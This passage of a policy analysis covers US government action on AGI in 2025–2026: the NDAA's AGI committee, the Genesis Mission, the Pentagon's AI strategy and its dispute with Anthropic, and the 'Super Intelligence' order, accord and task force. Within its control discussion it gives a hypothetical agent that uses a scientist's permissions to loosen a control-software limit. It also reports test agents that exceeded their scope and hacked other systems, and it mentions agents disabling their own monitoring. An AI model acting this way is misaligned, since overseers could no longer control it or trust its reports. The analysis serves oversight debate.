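Section 1535 mentions human override once, in requiring the strategy to assess how advanced AI would affect commanders, including "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence" through technical, policy or operational controls. A neighboring clause calls for guardrails that preserve "appropriate human decision making", but only "to the extent practical". These clauses address loss of control, and an honest assessment of override could be very useful. But section 1535 would not stop the Pentagon from using a system even if the assessment found that soldiers could not reliably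 override it.

*Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists the committee as one of the five, arguing that preparing for future risks requires leadership now. The committee's members are senior enough to change budgets and orders, but they are also extremely busy.

Congress told the Pentagon to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. On March 3, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the committee, whose tasks included some about China. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) reported that Banks wanted the committee to identify China's most influential AI figures, study Chinese security practices and investigate how someone might sabotage frontier models.

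*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), published by the Institute for Law and AI, reports no public sign by June 30, 2026, that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that it had met. This apparently had not changed by November. The committee may exist anyway, since the Pentagon doesn't have to announce it. The committee's report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027, with a public version.

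Basumallik and fellow analysts saw a real chance that the committee would make the Pentagon plan for AGI, but also a risk that its work would be a formality. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and is required to meet only once every three months, so it could meet just three or four times before the report. The Pentagon's record on related work is discouraging. In September, Blumenthal complained that the Pentagon was good at assessing risks but had so far avoided doing so for AI. By February 2026, its office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to an audit that *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) described.

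### Slowing down, winning first or studying the problem

| | June hearing | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | None | None unless enacted | Binds the Pentagon |
| **AGI or superintelligence** | A prize to some members and a danger to others | Something to prevent or manage | Something to plan for |
| **Who builds and runs it** | Companies | Companies, with nationalization as an option to study | Not covered |
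| **Race with China** | The main subject | Not mentioned | Study of adversaries' plans |
| **Loss of control** | Calls for testing | Compulsory tests, with no pass mark | Study of human override |

Members at the hearing mostly treated loss of control as a reason for the United States to win the AI race. Several were plainly frightened by what they heard. Krishnamoorthi called for holding back unsafe systems, but few others suggested that any American company should wait. Hawley and Blumenthal came closer to treating loss of control as a reason to slow down. Their bill would bar a company from releasing its model if it refused the tests, though a company that cooperated would lose only the time the tests took.

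Congress enacted only a study, limited to the military's own use of AI and its adversaries' plans. The study became law because it was part of the defense act, one of the few bills Congress passes every year, and because nobody had much reason to object to a committee with no budget and no power over companies. A compulsory testing program would have had to pass on its own against some very rich opponents.

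In section 1513 of the same act, Congress did consider the drawbacks of caution. The section requires the Pentagon to write security rules for its AI contractors and weigh the benefits against "slowing down" development, as Basumallik and colleagues note. Section 1533 requires a standard way to assess the Pentagon's AI models, but the compulsory assessments cover only systems with at least 500 users a year and exclude those still in research, so they could easily miss the most advanced system in a military laboratory. The Pentagon has until January 1, 2028, to complete these assessments, and the authority for the AGI committee expires the day before.

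## November 2025: the Genesis Mission and its first year

On November 24, 2025, while Congress was still working on the law that created the Pentagon's AGI committee, President Trump started the Genesis Mission by signing executive order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order directs the Energy Department to build a national AI system for scientific research and describes the effort as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The US-China commission had asked Congress for a Manhattan Project for AGI almost exactly a year earlier, but little in the rest of the order suggests that Trump had accepted its recommendation.

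### What Trump ordered

The mission's purpose is "to accelerate the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery". Trump lists six fields to start with: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors.

*Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (Department of Energy, 2025), published the same day, added the goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which requires about 7% growth a year. Progress will be hard to check, because a laboratory can publish twice as many papers without learning twice as much. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, mission director Darío Gil and two laboratory directors declined to judge the mission by a single result when they appeared together in November 2026.

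Gil is the department's under secretary for science. He was born in Spain and spent 22 years at IBM, where he became head of research. He now oversees 17 national laboratories and about 40,000 scientists, El País reported in *Darío Gil, el español al frente del mayor programa científico de Trump* (2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose him to run the mission. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, coordinates the other agencies.

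The order sets these deadlines, counted from the day Trump signed it:

| Deadline | Date | What the Energy Department must do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 scientific and technical challenges |
| 90 days | February 22, 2026 | Identify the computers, storage and networks available |
| 120 days | March 24, 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more securely |
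| 240 days | July 22, 2026 | Review which federal laboratories can run experiments that AI directs |
| 270 days | August 21, 2026 | "Seek to demonstrate" a first working version on at least one challenge |
| 1 year | November 24, 2026 | Send the president the first annual report |

Most of these tasks are lists, reviews and plans. Only the 270-day deadline calls for a working system, and even then the department only has to try to deliver one. Trump also committed no money, as McKenzie (2025) noted in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*. The order uses the phrase "subject to available appropriations", or a close variant, seven times.

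### From federal data to automated laboratories

The mission's central system, the American Science and Security Platform, is supposed to connect supercomputers, laboratory equipment, and decades of experimental data that the government already owns but has mostly kept apart. In November 2025 the Energy Department had the three fastest supercomputers on the main international ranking, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The platform also uses commercial cloud computers.

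MOAT-Core, one of the projects the department funded in October 2026, illustrates how the parts should fit together. A team led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will develop a shared AI system to run and design particle accelerators "autonomously", according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title uses the administration's new name for AI. An accelerator steers a beam of particles with magnets and electric fields. Its operators adjust hundreds of settings, many of which affect one another, and can take hours to get a good beam.

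The department describes MOAT-Core only briefly, but on the plan in Trump's order the work would go roughly like this:

1. The laboratories gather years of records of their accelerators' settings and the beams those settings produced, and convert the records to a common format.
2. Researchers use a supercomputer to train a model on these records. Given a set of magnet settings, the model predicts the beam. The order calls such models "domain-specific foundation models", meaning large models trained on the data of one scientific field.
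3. An AI agent proposes new settings, tries thousands of combinations on the model, and discards the bad ones.
4. The agent applies the best settings to the real accelerator. Sensors measure the beam, and the results go back into the records for the next round of training.

Gil calls this a "closed-loop system". In other fields, the last step would use a robotic laboratory that mixes chemicals or grows cells without a person at the bench. In February 2026, he told an audience that research could become a hundred times faster and that AI systems could carry out the whole scientific method, from choosing a hypothesis to analyzing the results, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026).

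A hundredfold speedup is believable for the third step in the accelerator example, because trying settings on a model takes a fraction of a second. It is much less believable for the whole loop, because a fusion reactor still takes years to build and a new alloy has to sit in a reactor for a long time before anyone knows how it ages.

The first step is also slower than it sounds. After a year, the laboratories had prepared hundreds of datasets, but Gil said that a huge amount of work remained and that "AI-ready" data is not the same as data available for download (FedScoop, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

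### Where the idea came from

The Energy Department had wanted a program like this since before the commission's report. Its laboratories held large workshops on AI for science in 2019. In July 2024 the department proposed Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), a program to prepare the laboratories' data for AI, build very large AI computers, develop safe and trustworthy models, and apply them to science, energy and national security. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to authorize $2.4 billion a year for it for five years, but Congress did not pass it.

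Part of the plan survived in the budget law that Trump signed on July 4, 2025. It gave the department $150 million to prepare laboratory data for AI and to start work on "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering. The law also refers to an "American science cloud". FedScoop reported that at a House hearing in December 2025, Gil announced the first $320 million for a program of that name and for groups developing "transformational" models. Genesis therefore began with programs already under way months before Trump named it.

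The Manhattan Project comparison predates Genesis. In April 2025, when the department published its list of 16 possible sites for data centers, Wright called the global race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan project". At the launch of Genesis, he said that the country's best minds had answered the call "from the Manhattan Project to the Apollo mission" and that the country was calling on them again. According to El País, Gil and Trump have both described Genesis as the administration's Manhattan or Apollo project.

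An energy secretary hardly needs the commission to suggest this analogy. His department grew out of the Manhattan Project, and it owns Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. Wright's April phrase does sound like the commission's, because he was talking about a race for AI itself and not about science. He may have picked it up from the commission, from Aschenbrenner's readers, or from the politicians who have called for new Manhattan Projects for decades. The table is a better guide to where the program came from:

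| | The commission's AGI program (2024) | The Energy Department's FASST proposal (2024) | Order 14363 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AGI as a goal** | Yes | No; AI for science, energy and security | No; faster scientific discovery |
| **Who builds and runs it** | Not settled; contracts with AI and cloud companies | The department and its laboratories, with partners | The department runs the platform; laboratories, universities and companies build on it |
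| **Race** | Race to AGI, against China | American leadership | A race for "global technology dominance", with no rival named |
| **Loss of control** | Nothing | Safe and trustworthy models as one of four parts | Nothing |

Genesis shares the analogy and some of the race language with the commission's AGI program. But its content comes almost entirely from the department's own plans, and it includes none of the commission's specific requests, such as multiyear contracts or a DX rating for AI equipment. The most important part of the department's 2024 plan that Genesis omits is the work on making models safe and trustworthy.

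Gil has also resisted the idea that the mission is about building AI. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, he complained that coverage was sometimes "overly centric on the AI", when the point was "AI for something". His description of AI as the newest instrument in the laboratory also suggests that he is not trying to build AGI.

One phrase in the order's opening section fits Gil's description less well. Trump says there that the mission will combine the country's research resources "to achieve dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". Gil talks about utilization, but "development" could mean only the scientific models or AI in general, and the order doesn't specify which.

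### The first year's projects

In March 2026 the Energy Department invited teams to apply for a share of $293 million. It received more than 5,000 proposals, which it called the largest response to a funding opportunity in its history. On July 22 it announced 278 winners. Universities lead 168 of these projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (Department of Energy, 2026). Companies are more common as partners and make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions.

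The largest project will receive $60 million over three years to use AI to make nuclear plants faster to build and cheaper to run. On October 8 the department added six smaller awards and 12 larger "Phase II" awards, which total $159 million, or about $13 million each. It gave a total of 297 projects for the year, though the two announcements add up to 296. The 12 larger projects include a digital copy of a fusion machine, tools for designing enzymes, and an effort to make a database of RNA structures five times larger.

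The Genesis Mission is organized more like an ordinary research grant program than like the Manhattan Project. Groves directed every contractor toward a single weapon, whereas Gil runs a competition in which hundreds of teams, mostly at universities, propose their own work on a list of national challenges. That list had grown to 33, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission*. The teams usually keep the rights to their inventions, and the government may use them. This is a sensible way to support science, where nobody knows in advance which project will succeed, but a team with $13 million couldn't train a model to compete with OpenAI's best.

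In July, Kratsios called Genesis the "crown jewel of American AI for science" in testimony to the House Science Committee (2026) and said it would be the central hub for such work across the federal government. By late November, about 15 agencies had joined Genesis. A consortium the department set up in February for companies, universities and other partners had grown from about 40 members in July to around 70.

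Most of the first year's work was preparation. The department unveiled a platform, and the mission gained cleaner datasets, teams and partners. The department has not announced a major discovery that depended on the platform. It would be unfair to expect one yet, because the first teams were chosen only four months before the anniversary and, according to the July announcement, selection did not guarantee funding. The first year therefore provides almost no evidence about whether AI can double the productivity of science.

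### New money, redirected money and credits

Adding up the sums attached to Genesis would give a misleading total, because some are in-kind donations, some come from existing budgets, and some are proposals that Congress has rejected or not yet passed.

| Source | Amount | What kind of money it is |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, December 2025 | $320 million | Existing funds, because Congress had not yet passed that year's budget for the department |
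| Energy Department, March 2026 | $293 million | Awards for research teams |
| About 15 federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Probably mostly existing research budgets, over an unstated period |
| Companies | $2.5 billion | Computing time, access to models and other contributions in kind |
| White House request for 2027 | $1.2 billion | Unspent money from another law; appropriators in both chambers refused |
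| Senate draft for 2027 | Up to $467.8 million | A new appropriation if it becomes law |

These rows may overlap. The agencies' $5 billion could include the Energy Department's awards.

The order supports the view that most of the $5 billion is redirected money rather than new funding for science. In it, Trump tells agencies to align their existing AI programs, datasets and research with the mission, so an agency can contribute by putting the Genesis name on work it had already planned. Aligning this work may still be useful if it lets researchers share data and computers.

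Eleven partners had promised the Genesis Mission $2.4 billion by October, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Anthropic and Google also took part. A credit for $1 million of computing time presumably costs the donor less than $1 million. The credits also get thousands of scientists used to the donors' products. Researchers will probably welcome them, but can't use them to hire a technician or repair a microscope.

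The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to oversee the mission. Sources differ on where the money would have come from. The House Science Committee's staff wrote that the administration had reallocated it from the Office of Science, the Energy Department's main funder of basic research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), it would have come from unspent money in the 2021 infrastructure law.

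The Research Service's account of the source is more specific and probably correct, but the staff's version describes the effect on science fairly well. The White House wanted to cut the Office of Science by $1.11 billion in the same budget, so the total for the under secretary's offices would have risen by only about $116 million. The department justified a 54% cut to biological and environmental research by writing that it "reduces lower priority efforts while focusing support on the Genesis Mission".

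Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). He could be right about its spending so far, but his denial is harder to reconcile with the budget request, which proposes cuts in some fields and cites the mission as a reason. House appropriators restored most of the money for biological and environmental research.

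A wider worry is that Genesis could grow while the rest of federal science shrinks. The president's 2027 budget would cut the National Science Foundation from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, a reduction about ten times the Senate's figure for Genesis. In Liu's *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (2026), Asad Ramzanali, a science official under Biden, welcomed the $293 million but pointed to the proposed cut, noting that the foundation had paid for decades of the research behind today's AI.

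Congress had not settled the mission's funding by the end of November 2026. House appropriators left out the new office, though *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026) reports that they expressed support for the mission and asked for more detail about its costs. The Senate committee's November draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three Energy Department offices, 39% of what the White House wanted. This is a ceiling within the offices' budgets, so some of the money may replace other research there.

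The department was running at its 2026 funding level under a stopgap law due to expire on December 11. Defense Daily reported in *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA* that Representative Chuck Fleischmann, a Tennessee Republican, had said in October that he expected the energy bill to pass by then. That looked optimistic, because lawmakers had less than two weeks after their Thanksgiving break and had not agreed on overall spending. Gil told FedScoop he had "no bigger priority" than Congress.

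The Senate's figure is the best available estimate of an annual budget. As a share of the 2024 economy, it comes to

$467.8 million ÷ $29 trillion ≈ 0.0016%

or about one 250th of the 0.4% that the Manhattan Project took in its peak year. If Congress had approved the full $1.2 billion, the share would have been 0.004%. Even if the agencies and companies spent all $7.5 billion of their commitments in a single year, it would reach only 0.026%, one fifteenth of the Manhattan Project's peak. At their planned rate, the Stargate partners would spend the Senate's whole annual figure in under a day and a half.

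Kratsios described Genesis at its launch as the "largest marshaling of the federal government's scientific apparatus since the Apollo Project". He might defend this by counting the laboratories and people involved, but Genesis is far from the largest by spending.

### Security, vetting and evaluation

The order sets strict requirements to prevent theft and unauthorized access. It requires the platform to meet "applicable classification, supply chain security, and Federal cybersecurity standards". Outside partners must follow strict rules on access to data, models and computers, and comply with export controls. The department must also set up procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization of users and collaborators". These requirements are sensible for a system that will hold nuclear weapons research as well as open science.

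The vetting rules also help prevent misuse, since a terrorist would have trouble getting an account. This matters because the program includes biotechnology, and a tool for designing useful enzymes or RNA could sometimes help someone design harmful ones.

In the order, "evaluation" means evaluation of the program. The annual report to the president must cover the platform's status, cooperation among the laboratories, the number and kind of users, scientific results, partnerships with companies, and any new powers the department needs. It does not have to cover tests of the models or accidents involving agents. If an agent damaged a laboratory instrument or copied files it had no permission to read, the department could leave that out and still submit a complete and accurate report.

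The order does not mention AGI, superintelligence, loss of control, human oversight or the safety of AI. The word "alignment" appears once, about keeping the list of challenges consistent with the administration's research priorities. Several steps depend on funding, but none depends on a safety test or on keeping control of a system.

In February 2026, Gil told FedScoop that every part of the work had a red team to attack the system and a blue team to defend it. "We're going to use the most powerful AI network to attack ourselves," he said. This is good practice against hackers, but it also means putting a strong AI system in a test environment and telling it to break into things. OpenAI was doing roughly the same thing before its agents got out and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The laboratories would need to contain the attacking system as carefully as they protect the target.

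### Does a science program need rules about control?

A defender of the order could argue that these omissions are reasonable. Deception isn't a concern with a model that predicts the shape of a particle beam from magnet settings. It produces numbers, as a weather model does, and people can switch it off. Requiring tests for scheming before anyone may use such a model would waste researchers' time.

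Scientists also have ways of catching errors. McKenzie reported that Gil and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler wrote in *Science* the day after the launch that AI must produce "verifiable results", with data, methods and code open to public scrutiny. If a model recommends an alloy that cracks, a laboratory test will expose the mistake. The laboratories also have safety rules that apply whether a person or a computer is in charge. Accelerators, for example, have interlocks that shut off the beam when a reading passes a safe limit, whatever command the software sends.

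This argument is convincing for the narrow scientific models but much weaker for the agents, which the order treats as a central part of the platform. Project teams get models of beams and plasmas, but they also get agent software and advanced models from industry partners. A general-purpose model from an AI company can still write code, use accounts and work around obstacles even when a physicist is using it.

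Suppose a physicist with every clearance the order could require asks an agent to produce a brighter beam by Friday. The agent finds that a limit in the control software is preventing this. It uses her permissions to change the limit, then reports that the beam is brighter. The vetting rules covered the physicist but not the agent acting on her behalf. An interlock would probably prevent an accident, because accelerator engineers have had decades to learn what can go wrong. A new robotic chemistry laboratory may not be as well protected.

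Publication and replication can reveal that a result was wrong, but they don't help much here either, because they take months and usually test only the result. Another laboratory could confirm the brighter beam without learning how the agent produced it.

The second reply to the defenders is that Genesis might speed up AI research itself. Semiconductors are one of its six starting fields, and better chips make more capable AI possible. Congress had already paid for work on "self-improving" scientific models, and the laboratories are learning to automate the whole cycle of forming a hypothesis, testing it and revising it. Researchers improve AI models through much the same cycle, and Aschenbrenner expected automating that research to lead from AGI to superintelligence in about a year.

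The direct effect is probably small so far. Fermilab's Genesis project on chip design, for instance, concerns chips that can survive radiation and extreme cold, which companies don't use to train large models. OpenAI and its competitors also spend far more on automating AI research than the Energy Department could. The risk would grow if the platform got a budget close to what its name suggests, or if AI companies got access to federal data and automated laboratories that they couldn't build themselves.

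Gil knows that people in the field worry about scaling up AI too quickly. According to Broadband Breakfast, he thinks progress in fusion and quantum computing, and a new generation of scientists used to working with AI, will win them over. That could persuade people who doubt that AI is useful, but those who worry about losing control of it already believe it is useful, and a system able to solve fusion would give them more reason to worry about whether anyone could stop it.

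The agents would need only fairly modest rules. The department could give each agent its own account with narrow permissions, keep a record of its actions that the agent cannot edit, and set equipment safety limits that software can't change. It could also require a team to show that it can reliably stop an agent before connecting it to a reactor, an accelerator or a laboratory that handles pathogens. A team that only wanted to predict how an alloy ages would not have to meet this requirement.

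## 2026: the Pentagon, the AI companies and the “Super Intelligence” orders

On January 9, 2026, three weeks after Congress told the Pentagon to plan for AGI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent his senior leaders a six-page AI strategy that doesn't mention AGI. He wanted the armed forces to use the models companies were already selling, and to get them much sooner.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy

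The strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, has a passage headed "Speed Wins", in which Hegseth tells his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The sentence is ambiguous. "Alignment" may have its technical sense here, but in a government memorandum the word more often means that offices and policies agree, and Hegseth uses "aligned" and "aligns" only that way elsewhere in the document. He may have meant that nobody should wait for every office to sign off. But the sentence comes in a passage about how fast the department adopts AI, and an officer who knows the technical term would probably read it as permission to field a model that doesn't fully do what its users want.

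If that is what Hegseth meant, the ranking makes sense for some uses. When a model that drafts supply orders gets a part number wrong, a clerk can correct it. But one of the strategy's seven "pace-setting projects" is to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it, and an imperfectly aligned agent in that role could do irreversible damage. Hegseth applies the same ranking to both uses and gives no evidence for it.

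Other parts of the strategy make testing easier to skip. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. He creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he lists testing and certification among the possible barriers. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said such barriers are "now treated as operational risks". The board can't waive the AI assessments that Congress required in the defense act, but the Pentagon has until 2028 to finish those.

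The strategy is full of race language, including "AI arms race", though it doesn't name China. Its organization is nearly the opposite of the Manhattan Project's. Under the heading "Competition > Centralized Planning", Hegseth calls for small, competing teams, and he plans to rely on the hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment in AI. The closest the strategy comes to a shared national system is a promise to support and use the Genesis Mission's computing platform.

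### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth also ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days, so that a company's usage policy could not restrict what the military did with a model. Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was using, wanted to keep two restrictions, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons.

In late February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop the restrictions. He also threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products,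 Hegseth went ahead with the label, and Anthropic sued.

Hegseth's position rested on the reasonable principle that an elected government, not a company, should decide how its soldiers use a lawful weapon. Aschenbrenner had argued much the same in 2024. Anthropic replied that current models are too unreliable to choose targets without a person, and that the law on surveillance had not caught up with what AI can do with data the government may legally collect. The dispute was therefore mostly about unreliability and abuse of power. It also bore indirectly on loss of control, since requiring a person to approve each attack is one of the simplest ways to keep control of a weapon.

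Hegseth was threatening to remove a developer's limits using the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used in 2023 to make developers report on the safety of their models. It is unclear whether he could have done so. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that an unrestricted Claude was a product it had never sold and that its usage policy was one of its regular terms. The Pentagon could have answered that deleting a clause from a contract doesn't create a new product. No court had to decide the question, because Hegseth chose to apply the label instead.

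The threat revived talk of nationalization because a government that can order a lab to change a model and hand it over has much of an owner's control without having to buy the company. Hawley and Blumenthal had raised nationalization in 2025 as a way to prevent a dangerous superintelligence, whereas a cabinet secretary was now considering compelling a company in order to free the military from its restrictions.

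But he wanted to use a finished product. He did not try to direct Anthropic's research, merge it with other labs or pay it to build AGI. He also had alternatives. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump cut Anthropic off. As long as several companies sell models of similar quality, the Pentagon can replace an uncooperative supplier, so seizing one would be a lot of trouble for little gain. That would change if one lab got far ahead of the rest, which is when Aschenbrenner expected the government to step in.

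### Test accidents and calls to slow down

By June the administration wanted to see models before their release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that drafts of executive order 14409 asked developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 90 days of early access. The signed order encourages them to give 30 days. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack, but neither description covers a system that acts against its own developer.

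In mid-2026, AI agents that American companies were testing acted outside their authorized scope, and some broke into other organizations' computers. The companies regained control, so these events meet only the looser definitions of loss of control, but they made the subject much harder to dismiss as speculation. They were also an example of the "demonstrable" risks that the Commerce Department had told CAISI to concentrate on in 2025.

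The companies' leaders then asked for restraint. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination among companies on how fast they advance, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) treats such requests as strong evidence, since industries rarely lobby for their own regulation or warn that their products could cause a catastrophe. Vice President Vance's 2025 objection that strict rules favor incumbents still applies to some extent. But a slowdown would hurt the leading companies more than it would hurt a startup, so self-interest doesn't fully explain the request.

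Trump refused, saying in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. On September 29 he hosted the technology executives for lunch at the White House, and afterwards Amodei told reporters that by working together "we can win safely", according to DNA India's *Trump renames AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*. This was much closer to the president's position than Amodei's essay had been. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the consensus at the meeting was that American leadership in AI mattered most for national security.

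Trump took three steps within six days:

| | Order 14434 (September 29) | White House accord (September 29) | Super Intelligence Force (October 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duties** | Agencies write "Super Intelligence" for AI; the science adviser drafts a legal definition | Companies set up four layers of controls and audits | Report to the president within 120 days |
| **Public money** | None | None | None announced |
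| **Powers** | Binds agencies only, with no penalties | None; the accord is voluntary | Can recommend, but not regulate |
| **Loss of control** | Nothing | Monitoring of alignment; no unintended hacking | Studies whether labs must report incidents |

### "Super Intelligence"

The order tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. They don't have to change existing rules or contracts, and they can't change the wording of a statute. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the order's full text, which provides no funding and assigns no cost except that of publishing the order.

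Trump explained the change by saying, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial," as quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week earlier he had complained at the United Nations that the word made the technology "sound fake". The Hindustan Times article connects the new name with AI's unpopularity and cites a poll in which 71% of people wanted stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data center in their community.

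For now, "Super Intelligence" (SI) has the same definition as "artificial intelligence" in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*. The term therefore applies to a spam filter as well as to a system that outperformed every scientist alive, and an agency that wanted to warn about the second would have trouble naming it. If the Energy Department announced safety rules for SI, a reader couldn't tell from the title whether the department was worried about losing control of a superintelligence or about a chatbot on its website.

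The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to send Trump a proposed legal definition that reflects the abilities described in the opening section. Those abilities are all beneficial, such as amplifying "human ingenuity" in science and medicine. They do not include the potential to escape human control, which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill made part of its definition of superintelligence.

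The new definition could matter if Congress adopted it. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that a broader or narrower definition would change which products fall under every law that relies on the current one. If Congress limited SI to the most advanced systems and then substituted the term throughout federal law, laws that now cover a program that screens job applicants might no longer apply to it.

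The 60-day deadline passed on November 28, and Kratsios had apparently published no definition by the start of December. He may have delivered one privately, because the order doesn't require him or Trump to make it public. On the day of the deadline, Trump complained online about a television presenter who had said "Artificial Intelligence". According to *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he wrote that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon make the new term mandatory. Trump didn't say in the post who would have to use it, and the September order gives Atkins no power to require it. Arnold & Porter reports that in October Trump called people who use the old term "THE ENEMY" but didn't name any penalty.

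### The accord with six companies

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has more substance than the order. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also called xAI) signed it with Trump. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although the signatories wrote that every company training or deploying frontier models should do the same.

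Each company promises to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and after deployment. The accord gives computer security and biological and chemical dangers as examples of what to watch for. Each company also promises that its models will "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee hears from both and makes sure any problems are fixed. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes these clauses at length.

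The clause on hacking plainly responds to the summer's accidents. The accord also uses "alignment" in its technical sense, which Trump's 2025 action plan never does. Because the promises cover training, they apply even to a model that a company uses only inside its own data center. The deployment ban in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not have covered such a model. Of Aschenbrenner's eight safety conditions, the accord comes close to meeting the one on monitoring, and the board committee is a weak version of the serious chain of command he called for.

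His first condition, high confidence before each step, is still unmet. If an auditor finds that a company's monitoring catches only half of a model's attempts to get around its restrictions, the accord calls for the company to fix the monitoring but doesn't require it to stop training the model in the meantime. Auditors check whether the controls work as the company intended, so a company that set modest goals for its controls could pass. The companies also choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, though the companies will meet regularly to write standards.

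Trump called the accord morally binding. Arnold & Porter sees ways it could also become legally binding. A company that falsely claims to have an independent auditor could face a deceptive-practices case, or an SEC case if its shares are publicly traded. Customers might write the four layers into their contracts, and a court might later treat them as the normal standard of care. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". These routes would all take years, and most start only after a company has broken a commitment or caused harm.

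### The task force under Jay Clayton

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. In *Trump unveils AI task force*, Ruberry (2026) lists Clayton and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as its heads. Clayton, the senior of the two, is a lawyer and former SEC chairman who had run the intelligence agencies for two months. The other vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hegseth and Vance are members.

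The Super Intelligence Force's job is to coordinate the government's efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", in Trump's words as quoted by STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). It must report to Trump and his chief of staff within 120 days, or by February 1, 2027, if the count began with the announcement.

The White House has released little about the task force, so most details come from press accounts of its charter. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the members will look at biological threats and at risks to banks, power, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply. They must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The most important item for loss of control is a proposal to study whether AI labs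 should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and "attempts to bypass safeguards in their systems".

A rule for reporting bypassed safeguards would need to explicitly cover both misuse, such as a user tricking a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, and early signs of losing control, such as an agent disabling its own monitoring. It would restore part of the reporting duty that Trump abolished on his first day back in office. Under Biden's version, companies had to report test results in advance, whereas under this one they would report after an incident.

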